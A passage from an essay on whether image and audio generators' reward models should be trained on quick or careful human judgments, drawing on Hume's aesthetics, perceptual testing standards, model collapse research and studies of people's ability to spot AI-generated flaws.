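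The kinsmen were right although everyone else disagreed, so a majority vote is a poor test of whether a flaw exists. But the key proves only that there was something to taste, not how much it harmed the wine, which both men had called good. Similarly, a careful judgment is strong evidence that a picture has a defect, but much weaker evidence of how severe the defect is.

It also has to be clear whose careful judgment counts. Hume's standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, a delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. Some philosophers object that this is circular, because it defines good art as what good critics approve of, and good critics as people who approve of good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume can identify good art independently, by whether it goes on pleasing people for centuries. Homer pleased audiences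 in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Hume's London. Such works provide general rules about what pleases, and critics can show that their taste is delicate by applying those rules.

Developers who choose raters for their agreement with artists, as the HPSv3 team did, face a similar objection. It's too early to know whether a newly generated picture's appeal will last, but developers could run a much shorter version of the test by asking people about the same pictures again after a few weeks and checking whether quick or careful first judgments better predicted the later ones.

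Hume thought one look was not enough. He says a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading of any work, so a critic should return to it and consider it in different lights. Returning to a work is different from examining it more closely. Hume adds that one kind of beauty, "florid and superficial", pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste", and people then reject it or value it much less. This describes the glowing portrait well, and perhaps also the oversaturated pictures that Hong and colleagues' generators made after training on HPSv2.

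### The point of view a work requires

The same essay also gives good arguments for matching ordinary use. Hume writes that every work of art "must be surveyed in a certain point of view", and that people in a different situation can't fully enjoy it. His example is a speech written for a particular audience, with its own interests and prejudices. A critic from another country or century has to imagine being in that audience. On this view, 20 centimetres is the wrong distance from which to judge a roadside poster.

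Hume adds that every work has "a certain end or purpose" and is better or worse as it is "more or less fitted to attain this end". Oratory should persuade, history should instruct, and poetry should please. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he assumed that everything people make has some purpose, and that few of these things exist purely for pleasure. His rule would therefore cover a product photograph or a presentation slide as well as a poem.

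Hume also thought the Italian poet Ariosto's other qualities outweighed his faults, such as mixing serious and comic styles and repeatedly interrupting his own story. If people turned out to enjoy these supposed faults, Hume argued, then "they cannot be faults". He thought no standard could decide between a reader who is very sensitive to blemishes and one who forgives twenty of them for one fine passage. So even careful raters who agree on every defect in two pictures may reasonably disagree about which picture is better.

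Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to its owner and his friends, but he insists that a delicate taste for beauty is different because it is the source of the finest enjoyments. Noticing sixth fingers in generated images seems closer to having a delicate palate, since it mostly spoils pictures that other people enjoy.

The passages on attention and on point of view are compatible if the point of view determines the audience and its situation but doesn't require the critic to be as distracted as the audience. For a picture in a phone feed, this suggests judging it at phone size and from the usual distance, but with full attention and more than one look. This is more careful than ordinary viewing but doesn't go as far as the closest practical inspection.

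Someone who wants reward models to match the conditions in which people will actually see the pictures might answer that distraction is part of the situation feed pictures are made for. Hume doesn't settle this in his essay. But under his rule that a work should be judged by how well it achieves its purpose, an attentive critic can judge how well a picture works on inattentive viewers, much as Taobao's annotators did when they predicted shoppers' clicks.

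### Where should inspection stop?

The main objection to a scrutiny target is that closer inspection has no natural end. At twice the normal size, a viewer may notice a sixth finger. At four times, the skin texture may start to repeat, and at 16 times every slanted edge looks jagged. Even an excellent photograph contains sensor noise. If the target is the condition that makes defects easiest to notice, it will keep changing with better equipment and more patience, and the ranking of the pictures may keep changing too. At some magnification every picture has visible defects, so finding one no longer helps to tell good pictures from bad.

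Someone can keep checking what a digital picture shows even after enlarging it to the point where its pixels reveal nothing new. A patient viewer could work out whether the shadows fit the time on a clock in the background, or whether the flowers by the road ever bloom in the same month. People who look hard for faults may also find imaginary ones, which could be why Kamali and colleagues' participants still mistook some real photographs for generated images even with plenty of time.

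"Look more closely" doesn't define a target until somebody chooses where to stop and gives a reason, though this objection doesn't show that a quick look is right. One possible stopping point is the limit of what people can see, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people can learn to see differences they now miss, so that limit can move.

Engineers who test image and sound compression have long faced the same choice, because they need to find damage that most people would overlook. Their standards specify how hard to search for it.

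### The flicker test

Many devices compress pictures on the way to the screen, for example between a phone's graphics processor and its display panel, and users should never notice. *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation — Part 2* (ISO/IEC 29170-2, 2015) sets out how to test whether such compression is "visually lossless", meaning that people can't tell the result from the original under specified viewing conditions.

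Sudhama, Cutone and colleagues (2018), in *Visually Lossless Compression of High Dynamic Range Images*, used a flicker test to evaluate two compression methods. An observer sees two copies of a picture side by side. One alternates between the original and the compressed version five times a second, so any visible difference appears as flicker. The other shows only the original. The observer has four seconds to say which side flickers, and a tone sounds after a wrong answer.

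Someone who sees no difference is right 50% of the time by guessing. Someone who sees it on half of the trials and guesses on the rest is right 75% of the time, and engineers call a difference of this size a just noticeable difference. Under the recommended rule, a method passes if no observer is right more than 75% of the time. Sudhama and colleagues call this rule extremely sensitive to outliers, since a single keen observer can make a method fail. The display industry's association VESA looks at the average and spread of observers' results instead. Choosing between these rules partly means deciding whether to protect the most sensitive viewer or most viewers.

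The test also limits viewing distance and the choice of pictures. The observers sat 128 centimetres from a 65-inch television, which gave 60 pixels per degree, about the same as watching Full HD from three screen heights. Sudhama and colleagues chose 20 hard-to-compress pictures from about 10,000 candidates, avoiding impossible cases such as pictures that resemble white noise.

Flicker makes differences much easier to see than they are in normal use. Au, Allison and Wilcox (2025), in *Forced Choice Methods for Assessing Visual Fidelity*, compared tests with and without flicker on stereoscopic pictures and video. They concluded that the flicker test is very unlikely to miss a flaw that people would see in normal viewing, but that the flaws it finds may not matter in practice. The flicker test therefore suits a manufacturer who wants reassurance that people won't notice the compression. It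 would suit a reward model less well, because the generator would lose points for flaws that nobody would see in normal viewing.

### Magnifying flaws and scaling back

The flicker test is designed to judge whether a compression method passes, not to rank methods. Cutone, Wilcox and Allison (2017) point out that the statistics the standard recommends don't compare one method with another. The JPEG committee therefore developed a way to measure small differences on a scale. ISO/IEC published it in February 2026 as *Information technology — JPEG AIC Assessment of image coding — Part 3*, or JPEG AIC-3.

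Observers see two compressed versions of a picture and say which differs more from the original. 80% of the answers come from comparisons in which the software exaggerates the damage. It alternates both versions with the original ten times a second, and can also double their size and double each pixel's difference from the original. The pictures stay on screen for eight seconds, and observers have three more seconds to answer. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) had already used every combination of these three techniques.

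The other 20% of answers concern pictures without exaggeration. Observers have 30 seconds and must press a button at least once to see the original in the same place. These answers make it possible to convert the exaggerated differences back to their size in normal viewing. The scale comes from the formula

P(correct) = Φ(0.6745 · d),

where d is the difference in just noticeable differences, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. A difference of one unit gives 75% correct answers, half a unit gives 63%, and two units give 91%.

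In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024), Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues tried the method before it became a standard. They collected about 440,000 answers on 250 compressed pictures, made from five originals with five compression methods. Exaggeration roughly doubled the measured differences, and the converted scores generally matched those from the plain pictures. The conversion made the results about twice as precise, which would have taken roughly four times as many answers with plain pictures alone.

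This is a good answer to the objection that inspection never ends. The magnification can stop at a factor of two because its purpose is to measure more precisely how pictures look without it. A developer could aim for how pictures look in ordinary viewing and still use close inspection to measure that.

However, the conversion from magnified judgments to ordinary ones differed from picture to picture. Testolina and colleagues got the best results with a separate curve for each of the 25 combinations of original and compression method, even after a statistical penalty for the extra complexity. The differences are probably larger with generated pictures, because ordinary viewing is unlikely to hide a sixth finger and a slack guitar string to the same degree.

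Most of the procedure also needs an original, which a generated picture lacks, so only the zoom can be used. The standard measures fidelity, which ISO/IEC defines as closeness to the source image, rather than appeal, which is how pleasing a picture is. A sharpened copy can be more appealing than its source but can't have higher fidelity. Reward models mostly predict appeal, so their scores should reflect how much a flaw matters as well as how visible it is.

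Close inspection by a crowd can also be wasteful, because some people don't look carefully even when software magnifies the damage. Testolina and colleagues recruited workers on MTurk and rejected any batch with less than 70% correct answers on easy questions, which compared the original with its most damaged version. They had to reject nearly half of the batches, both with and without magnification.

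Software may also measure small differences poorly. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, prepared 9,618 compressed versions of 70 pictures, spaced about a fifth of a just noticeable difference apart, and scored them with 36 automatic quality measures. The scores disagreed substantially, especially for compression by neural networks, which can invent plausible details. The data set doesn't yet include people's judgments, so it can't show which measures are right. But a reward model that handles obvious differences well could still be unreliable on subtle ones, even if its raters looked closely.

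### Expert listeners

The strictest listening test in common use is BS.1116, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, as *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015). It is for flaws so small that people can detect them only under carefully controlled conditions. Using it for more obvious flaws wastes effort and may give less reliable results. MUSHRA, which Lechler and colleagues used, is the ITU's 2015 recommendation for intermediate quality.

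Only expert listeners take part, and twenty are often enough. Before the test, they hear all the material and discuss its flaws, preferably in small groups. Each then works alone and can switch freely between three versions of a short recording. Version A is always the original. One of B and C is also the original and the other is the processed version, but the listener doesn't know which is which. The listener grades B and C against A, from 5.0 for an imperceptible difference to 1.0 for a very annoying one, and can repeat the recording as often as necessary.

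The hidden original provides a way to check listeners' judgments, as the key did in Hume's story. If listeners' grades show that they can't tell it from the processed version, the organizers may exclude them. But ITU says it is never justifiable to remove people because their grades differ from the average, so Sancho's kinsmen could not have been excluded just for their unusual verdicts. Developers of reward models often filter for agreement, but they could instead add known flaws to some pictures and check who finds them.

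Close inspection can also involve more than one condition. ITU's BS.1116 notes that some flaws are easier to hear on headphones and others on loudspeakers, and recommends preliminary tests to decide which to use. A target based on close inspection of sound may therefore need to include both.

The organizers look for recordings that are especially hard for the system under test, but the recordings must be suitable for a real broadcast. They can't use signals built only to break the system, and they should consider how often such material goes on air. These limits keep the test relevant to real broadcasting, even though the listening itself is far from ordinary.

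ITU uses such a demanding test because people will use an audio system for a long time and under many conditions, and will eventually come across its flaws. A short session with experts substitutes for those years of exposure, and the results aren't primarily intended to describe what the general public would hear. The same reasoning could apply to a generator that repeats a flaw across millions of pictures, because people may learn to recognize it, as many already recognize waxy skin. The reasoning is harder to apply to a one-off error in a picture that each viewer sees once and forgets.

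## What harm can a defect do if its first viewers miss it?

A picture that everyone forgets within seconds still exists as a file, which somebody may later enlarge, edit, cite or train a model on. The case for the casual look rests on the assumption that a defect nobody perceives harms nobody. Whether that's true depends on how the defect could cause harm.

A blemish does harm only when somebody sees it. In late 2025 a large Christmas mural appeared above riverside restaurants in Kingston, southwest London. According to eNCA's *Londoners baffled by bizarre Christmas mural*, it seemed at first glance to show a jolly crowd, but a closer look revealed warped faces and dogs with the heads of birds. These defects would have done no harm if every passer-by had only glanced at the mural.

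A false detail can mislead people because they don't notice it. In February 2026, readers alerted the software engineer Vincent Driessen to what looked like an AI-generated copy of his best-known diagram on Microsoft's Learn site, which teaches developers. The original shows how programmers can split their work into branches and merge them again. Driessen (2026) writes on his blog that some arrows in the copy were missing and others pointed the wrong way. A student who misses a backwards arrow, and so doesn't know to ignore it, may learn the method wrong. The advert for a bag with a pocket that the real bag lacks can mislead shoppers in the same way.

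A latent fault may never look wrong to anyone, but it matters when the file gets a new use. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) passed real photographs through the part of the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that compresses and rebuilds pictures. They then trained software to recognize objects from the rebuilt photographs and tested it on untouched ones. It was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% after training on the originals. When they filtered out everything except fine detail, the gap was much larger, with 37.6% accuracy for the rebuilt photographs and 51.6% for the originals. People would probably struggle to see what the rebuilt photographs had lost.

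So the premise holds for blemishes, provided that nobody looks more closely later. It fails for false details and latent faults.

### Enlarging, cropping and printing

Suppose a picture is 7 centimetres wide on a phone held at 40 centimetres, and a face in the crowd takes up a twentieth of the picture's width. The face covers half a degree of the viewer's visual field. If somebody prints the picture six metres wide, the face covers 1.7 degrees from ten metres away and nearly six from three metres. People waiting underneath it for a restaurant table also have much longer to look than the phone viewer did.

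Cropping a picture changes what people pay attention to, as well as the picture's size. A backpack strap that merges into a jacket, one of the functional errors Kamali and colleagues describe, is easy to miss in the full picture. If a shop crops the picture to advertise the backpack, the strap becomes part of the main subject.

Enlarging can also create defects. A small picture looks soft when stretched, so people sharpen it with AI tools, which have to guess the missing detail. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, describes an AI-enhanced version of an extremely blurry video frame. It had crisp details where the original was indistinct, including an officer with no head and no hands. The frame came from a real video, but these tools have to guess in much the same way when they sharpen a smudged hand in the background of a generated picture.

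Once a picture is on a wall, a defect costs more to fix, and people who had no say in it may have to deal with the consequences. Kingston's council told The Independent that it had no part in the Christmas mural there and that the landowner had removed it. The manager of a restaurant below had to handle complaints about something the landlord had put up. The mural is weak evidence of harm from defects, though, because a restaurant manager told London Centric that most of the people who complained objected to what they took to be a message about immigration. *“Lovecraftian”: Huge AI-generated Christmas mural removed after going viral*, in the Daily Dot, also mentions unconfirmed reports that an artist made the mural, so some of the distortions may have been deliberate.

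### From a phone to good speakers

A phone speaker reproduces very little bass, so raters on phones may miss a low hum in a generated song, even though the hum is loud when somebody plays the song at a party. Sound engineers often narrow the gap between the loud and quiet parts of a recording and then turn up the whole recording, which makes any hiss in the quiet parts louder. Hiss is also easier to hear on headphones than on a loudspeaker, as Naderi and Möller found, so headphone listeners may well notice hiss in a vocal track that raters missed on a phone. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with generated music.

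### Repeated editing

Many AI editors redraw the whole picture even for a small change. In an example from *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Google's editor Nano Banana filled a four-panel manga page one panel at a time. By the time it had drawn the third panel, a girl's expression in the first had changed, though nobody had asked for that.

Each redrawing adds small errors, and the next one starts from a picture that contains them. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, say this happens because developers train editors on clean pictures, but from the second edit onwards an editor works on its own output. When they repeatedly told editors to leave a picture unchanged, the picture drifted a little further from the original each time. Errors too small to see after one edit may be obvious after several.

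They then gave several editors 100 pictures, with ten instructions for each, and had GPT-4o grade every result. They counted a picture as collapsed once it looked degraded after two edits in a row. The last column gives the share of pictures for which all ten edits followed the instructions and kept the rest of the picture consistent.

| Editor | Collapsed by edit 5 | Collapsed by edit 10 | All ten edits successful |
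| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-1 | 35% | 69% | 1% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 10% | 55% | 3% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 16% | 61% | 15% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 1% | 25% | 12% |

After three edits, none of these editors had collapsed on more than 3% of the pictures, so a shorter test would have missed most of the problem. Zhao and colleagues also trained the last three editors, which are open models, to work from their own imperfect outputs. This cut their collapse rates after ten edits to between 2% and 4%.

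The best commercial editors may not have solved the problem, although the table suggests they have. Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026), in *Banana100*, asked Nano Banana Pro to copy pictures exactly, up to 100 times in a row, and found obvious noise after about five to ten copies. They relied on their own observations and user reports instead of collecting ratings, and they chose pictures with difficult textures, such as moss and a peacock feather. But GPT-4o may have overlooked noise in Zhao and colleagues' pictures that a person would have seen.

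*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic quality measures that had detected the noise in Tang and colleagues' pictures. GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite still averaged about 4.2 out of 5 after four edits, but their averages had fallen to between 3.51 and 3.83 by the eighth. The newest editing models therefore seem to delay the damage more than they prevent it.

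An experiment in *FreqEdit* (2025) suggests that small changes to the first picture can cause serious defects in later edits. The image editors tested usually stayed reliable for about five edits. When the researchers smoothed or sharpened the picture once before editing began, its subject became deformed as early as the third edit. They didn't test defects from a generator, but those could plausibly have a similar effect if they alter fine detail.

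### Citing a picture as evidence

The enhanced frame that Thompson describes came from a video of immigration agents in Minneapolis shortly before they shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in January 2026. According to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), the image spread across social media, and Senator Dick Durbin displayed it in a speech on the Senate floor. His office said its staff hadn't realized until afterwards that the image had been altered. The image also led some people to claim that Pretti was holding a weapon in his right hand, although verified footage showed that it was a phone.

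The image had a blemish, an officer with no head, that anyone who looked carefully could have noticed. It also misrepresented what Pretti was holding, which people could discover only by comparing the image with the footage.

This weakens the case for a scrutiny target as a cure for misinformation. A generator trained on careful judgments would probably have given the officer a head, but the object in Pretti's hand could have been just as wrong, and the image would have been more convincing. Driessen makes a similar point about his diagram. People recognized it as a bad copy partly because it contained the nonsense phrase "continvoucly morged", and he worries about copies without such obvious signs. Developers who want to prevent false details need a reward based on checking pictures against a source.

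### Training later models

Developers train generators on pictures from the web, which now include many generated ones. A survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with showing that indiscriminate training on generated content causes "irreversible defects". In this process, which researchers call model collapse, rare things disappear first, and later the model's outputs become narrow and repetitive.

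Chance alone can make rare things disappear. If one picture in 10,000 shows a person with a prosthetic arm, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A new model trained only on a sample with none may never draw a prosthetic arm, and the same goes for any model trained on its outputs.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that such experiments usually threw away the old data after each round, whereas data on the web accumulates. They trained series of models on short stories, molecules and photographs of faces. In some series, each model's outputs replaced the previous data, and in others they were added to it. Replacing the data made the models worse in all three cases. When the data accumulated, the language models did not get worse, and the molecule models stayed about the same.

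A simple linear model helps to explain the difference. Let e be the error after training once on real data. If new data replace old, each round adds another e, so after n rounds the error is

n · e.

If the data accumulate, the outputs added in round i make up only 1/i of the total, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks to e/i². The error is then

e · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.65e. After ten rounds, replacement gives 10e and accumulation gives 1.55e.

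The face generators did less well. Even with accumulation, their error rose slowly, and their images lost minor details such as glasses. These generators were small and of an older type, so the result may not apply to current ones.

Later work has disputed how much protection accumulation gives. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves for simplified models that generated data generally does lasting harm unless its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models collapse even with accumulation. Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as an error that keeps growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares the error from mixed data with the error from the same amount of real data. Both can be right,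 because an error can stop growing and still be larger than it would have been with real data alone.

These results mostly concern random errors, but a reward model also selects among outputs. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) notes that retraining on outputs filtered by a reward model implicitly optimises for that model's preferences. Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures have a hidden defect, and a filter trained on casual judgments keeps those pictures 1.5 times as often as clean ones because they are also more striking. The developer mixes the filtered pictures with flawless real photographs, trains a new generator that reproduces the mix, and repeats this ten times.

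| Share of generated pictures in the mix | Share with the defect after ten rounds |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 37% |
| 80% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0.06% |

While the defect is rare, its share grows if the proportion of pictures that are generated, multiplied by the filter's bias, is more than 1. This product is 1.2 when 80% of the pictures are generated and 0.75 when 50% are. Enough real data therefore makes the defect die out even though the filter favours it. The example leaves out any new defects that each generator adds, which real data would dilute but not remove.

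Several developers try to keep generated pictures out of their training data. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) describes removing them so that the generator wouldn't learn their artifacts. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes using software to detect them and also dropping every picture from sources with a high proportion of them. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that even a small fraction of generated pictures gave its generator's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. Meituan excluded them from the early stages of training and later added a few selected by hand. It also used a detector of AI-generated pictures as one of its rewards, to push the generator towards realistic texture. For *LPM* (2026), a system that restores damaged video, the developers removed generated pictures for a similar reason.

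Later developers need these filters because earlier generators made damaged pictures, and some of those pictures get into training data anyway. Tang and colleagues found obvious distortions of faces and textures in Pico-Banana-400K, a public data set for training image editors. The distortions were in the part of the set where pictures had been edited repeatedly, especially after five or six edits.

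Prettier pictures can also be worse training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues made 100,000 pictures of 200 kinds of object with each of 13 generators released from 2022 to 2025, and trained object-recognition software on each set. Software trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, recognized 45.5% of real photographs. Software trained on pictures from Qwen-Image, released in August 2025, recognized 9.9%, compared with 73.0% for software trained on real photographs.

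Much of this decline came from a lack of variety. The prompts contained only the name of the object, and newer generators tended to produce a centred object against a plain or blurred background. Longer prompts improved variety a lot, but texture was still weak. Inspecting single pictures closely might therefore lead to better texture, but it couldn't reveal that a generator keeps making the same picture.

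### Leaving the problem to whoever reuses the file

Most outputs are probably never enlarged, printed or cited, because a person has to pick out a particular picture for those uses, although nobody seems to have counted. This is a reason to accept the casual look, but it is less convincing for training, because developers collect pictures in bulk. The HunyuanImage team started with more than ten billion, and a collection like that can include pictures that nobody looked at twice.

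A better answer is that whoever reuses a picture can inspect it then. A landlord who is about to print a mural can spend five minutes looking at it, which takes far less time than having raters inspect millions of pictures that nobody will print. This works well if the person who inspects the picture is also the one harmed by mistakes. But Kingston's landlord left the restaurants to deal with complaints, and the wrong arrows in Microsoft's diagram would have misled students. PC Gamer reports that Microsoft removed the diagram only after Driessen complained.

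The person also needs a reason to look. Durbin's staff took the enhanced frame for an ordinary photograph that had circulated widely online. According to PolitiFact, the frame carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's software can detect. A check would therefore have shown that somebody had made or edited the image with Google's AI. Such a check works only if the AI tool adds a watermark that the person can detect.

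Software can't yet be relied on to inspect the pictures either. Tang and colleagues tried 23 automatic quality measures, and 21 of them gave better scores to some of the visibly noisier copies. On one measure, where lower is better, a picture's score went from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies. The two measures that worked were recent and built on large vision-language models. Nano Banana Pro produces a summary of its reasoning with each picture, and the first mention of the noise in these summaries came after an average of 20 to 37 copies, depending on the picture.

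Repairing an existing file is often difficult, even though people can ask for a better version when they need one. In Tang and colleagues' tests, telling Nano Banana Pro to remove noise at every step did not preserve the pictures. Zhao and colleagues tried to train an editor to restore a clean picture from a degraded one, but found this hard because the editor had to undo the errors of several edits at once. In an example from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), an editor was repeatedly told to correct the characters' hands or make the picture clearer. The first two edits changed the hands and left the rest mostly intact, but later ones covered faces, hair and background with speckles. One or two repairs may therefore be safe, especially if the user keeps the earlier versions.

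Making a new picture from the same prompt avoids the accumulated damage, but the new picture will usually differ from the one the user liked. If developers trained the generator only on casual judgments, the new picture will probably also have the same kinds of hidden defect. Users can get a better version on request only if a developer has already trained a generator, or at least a reward model to choose among its outputs, on judgments from closer inspection.

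## Does training for the quick look weaken people's ability to detect flaws?

Leaving inspection to whoever reuses a picture assumes that people can still find a flaw when they look for one. Training generators on quick judgments might undermine this assumption in two ways. It might remove the flaws that people notice at a glance and leave the ones they miss, making flaws harder to find even if people's eyesight and judgment stay the same. People might also get worse at detecting flaws if they see so many subtly wrong pictures that they come to accept them as normal. The first effect follows fairly directly from how training works, but there is little evidence for the second.

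### What a clean first impression is worth

Suppose that 20% of a generator's pictures have an obvious defect, which people catch at a glance 90% of the time. Another 10% have a hidden defect, which they catch 10% of the time. The remaining 70% are clean, and nobody mistakes a clean picture for a flawed one. By Bayes' rule,

P(flawed | nothing noticed) = flawed pictures that pass / all pictures that pass.

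Of 100 pictures, 30 are flawed. The 70 clean ones pass the glance, as do two with obvious defects and nine with hidden ones. A glance that finds nothing therefore lowers the chance that a picture is flawed from 30% to 11/81, or 14%.

Suppose training then gets rid of nearly all the obvious defects, while hidden ones either stay as common as before or double.

| Generator | Obvious defects | Hidden defects | Chance of a flaw before looking | Chance after a clean glance |
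| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| After training, hidden defects unchanged | 1% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| After training, hidden defects doubled | 1% | 20% | 21% | 19% |

Seeing no flaw at a glance lowered the chance that a picture was flawed by 16 percentage points before training, but lowers it by only about two afterward. A picture that passes a glance is still less likely to be flawed than before training if hidden defects have not become more common. If they have doubled, it is more likely to be flawed, even though the generator makes fewer flawed pictures overall.

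In this example, viewers are as able to detect flaws as they were before. If they looked closely enough to catch 95% of all defects, finding nothing would cut the chance of a flaw from 21% to about 1%. People's ability was also unchanged on the programming task in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They accepted more wrong programs after the model's training because the programs had changed.

Studies of detection partly fit this account. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* reviews nine studies of how people view synthetic faces, artworks, medical images and videos. The most consistent result was that detection got harder as the material became more realistic and had fewer visible anomalies.

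Newer generators don't always make pictures harder to recognize as generated. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, asked 524 people to tell real portraits from generated ones. Judging one portrait at a time, people got about 57% right when the generated ones came from StyleGAN2, released in 2020. They got 89% right with Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, and 78% with the image generator in GPT-5, from 2025.

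The types of error help explain this. In 100 portraits from GPT-5, the team found no visible errors in teeth, eyes, ears, earrings, glasses or clothes, but more than half of the portraits looked too perfect. Raters may well like that polish, and if they do, training on their votes won't discourage it. People can then tell at a glance that a picture is generated without knowing whether a backpack strap merges into a jacket. None of these studies compared a generator before and after training on quick judgments, so the size of the selection effect is unknown.

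### Do people get used to flawed pictures?

No published study appears to test directly whether seeing subtly flawed pictures weakens people's ability to detect flaws. Researchers would have to show one group many such pictures over weeks or months and another group clean ones, without pointing out any flaws. They would then compare how many flaws each group found before and after this exposure. The existing evidence comes from short experiments and surveys.

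Research on perceptual adaptation provides the best reason to take seriously the risk that people will become worse at detecting flaws. After people look at horizontally squeezed faces, a normal face looks stretched. According to *Visual adaptation and face perception*, a slightly squeezed face then looks most like the original. *Body Image Distortion and Exposure to Extreme Body Types* describes a similar effect in experiments where people looked at digitally thinned bodies and afterwards saw unaltered ones as wider than they were. Many psychologists take such results to mean that people's sense of what is average has shifted.

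In *Face adaptation*, Kloeckner, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found the effect with contrast, which is closer to what image generators get wrong. They showed people celebrities' faces with strongly raised or lowered contrast, then asked them to pick the original from pairs containing an original and a slightly altered version. People tended to pick whichever version was closer to the faces they had seen earlier, even after a five-minute break.

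How long adaptation lasts seems to depend on what has changed. In earlier experiments that Kloeckner and colleagues review, strongly increased colour saturation had an effect after three seconds but not after five minutes, while changes to the spacing of facial features had effects for at least a week. *A category contingent aftereffect for faces labelled with different religious affiliation* also reports an effect after seven days.

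These results make it plausible that people become worse at detecting flaws that shift every picture in the same direction, such as waxy skin or oversaturated colours. Raters used to oversaturated colours might find natural ones dull, and a reward model trained on their votes would push the generator towards even more saturation. If adaptation to saturation fades within minutes, though, this would mostly affect long rating sessions.

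Adaptation is a much poorer model for errors like an extra finger or a slack guitar string. These errors differ from picture to picture, so they don't push people's sense of what is normal in any one direction. People also see real hands all day, which should help correct any shift.

Surveys offer weak evidence that people with more exposure to AI-generated content are better at detecting it, not worse. In Kim and Kim's portrait study, people who reported seeing more of it did somewhat better at detection. Moeßner and Adel (2024), in *Human vs. AI*, found the same among 200 people, average age about 26, who each judged 60 images. They also cite two earlier studies in which experience made no significant difference.

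These are correlations, and people who are good at spotting generated images may simply take more interest in them. In Kim and Kim's statistical model for phone users, exposure also accounted for only about a twentieth of the link between age and accuracy. More importantly, people who say they often see generated images must know that the images were generated, perhaps because they made them. Erosion is supposed to come from flawed pictures that people take to be fine, and survey respondents can't report pictures they never noticed.

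Practice alone seems to have little effect. In Pavão's experiment, people scored 53.3% in their first sessions, and the average over all 233 sessions was 53.8%. This implies about 55% in the 68 repeat sessions, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Pavão doesn't mention telling people which images they got wrong.

### Showing people what they missed

Feedback can help people learn to detect flaws, but the kind of feedback matters. For *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019), researchers built a neural network that removed objects from photographs. More than 15,000 people guessed which of two images it had altered, and learned after each guess whether they were right. The images came in random order, so later ones were no easier on average. Over ten images, accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points. The paper concludes that people's ability to detect fakes may increase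 as fakes become more common.

A later experiment found no benefit from the same kind of feedback. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) divided 1,200 people into a control group and five groups that each received a different short lesson. Everyone then judged ten generated images and five real ones, and about 70% returned two weeks later to judge a new set. The table shows how often participants recognized the generated images.

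| Lesson | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 64% |
| Written tips on common errors | 69% | 68% |
| The same tips with example pictures | 74% | 68% |
| A game of finding the error | 66% | 62% |
| Ten images with right-or-wrong feedback | 60% | 64% |
| An explanation of how generators work | 64% | 64% |

Only the two sets of tips produced a significant gain, and the gain was nearly twice as large with pictures that showed where the errors were. People who learned only whether they were right or wrong did no better than people who had no lesson.

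The results of the two experiments may differ because the 2019 participants had two pictures to compare and only one kind of alteration to learn. Geissler and colleagues' participants saw single pictures with several kinds of error, so feedback that a picture was fake left them to work out why. The 2019 experiment also measured progress during the feedback, not afterwards.

Two weeks later, no group did significantly better than the control group. The people who had seen example pictures were still five points ahead, but with fewer participants this could be chance. The control group's accuracy hadn't changed significantly, although its members presumably kept seeing generated images online. There is therefore no sign that such exposure quickly weakens people's ability to detect flaws, but two weeks is too short to rule out a slow decline.

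Guo and colleagues followed people for longer, training all 524 participants with a video and practice questions with an explanation of each answer, then retesting the 342 who came back after five months. Accuracy had changed by −7 to +6 points, depending on the group and task, and none of the declines was statistically significant. This is the closest thing to a long-term study of the same people, but it tests how well they retain training. It had no untrained comparison group, the main retest reused images participants had already seen, and those who had forgotten most may have been less likely to return.

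Training also worked better when it matched the generator. Lessons about GPT-5's typical errors raised accuracy on single portraits from 82% to 94%. A general course covering all five generators barely changed accuracy for GPT-5's portraits. It lowered accuracy for Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 88% to 81%, largely because people became too suspicious of real photographs. An inspector who remembers all their training can therefore still have outdated skills when the generator changes.

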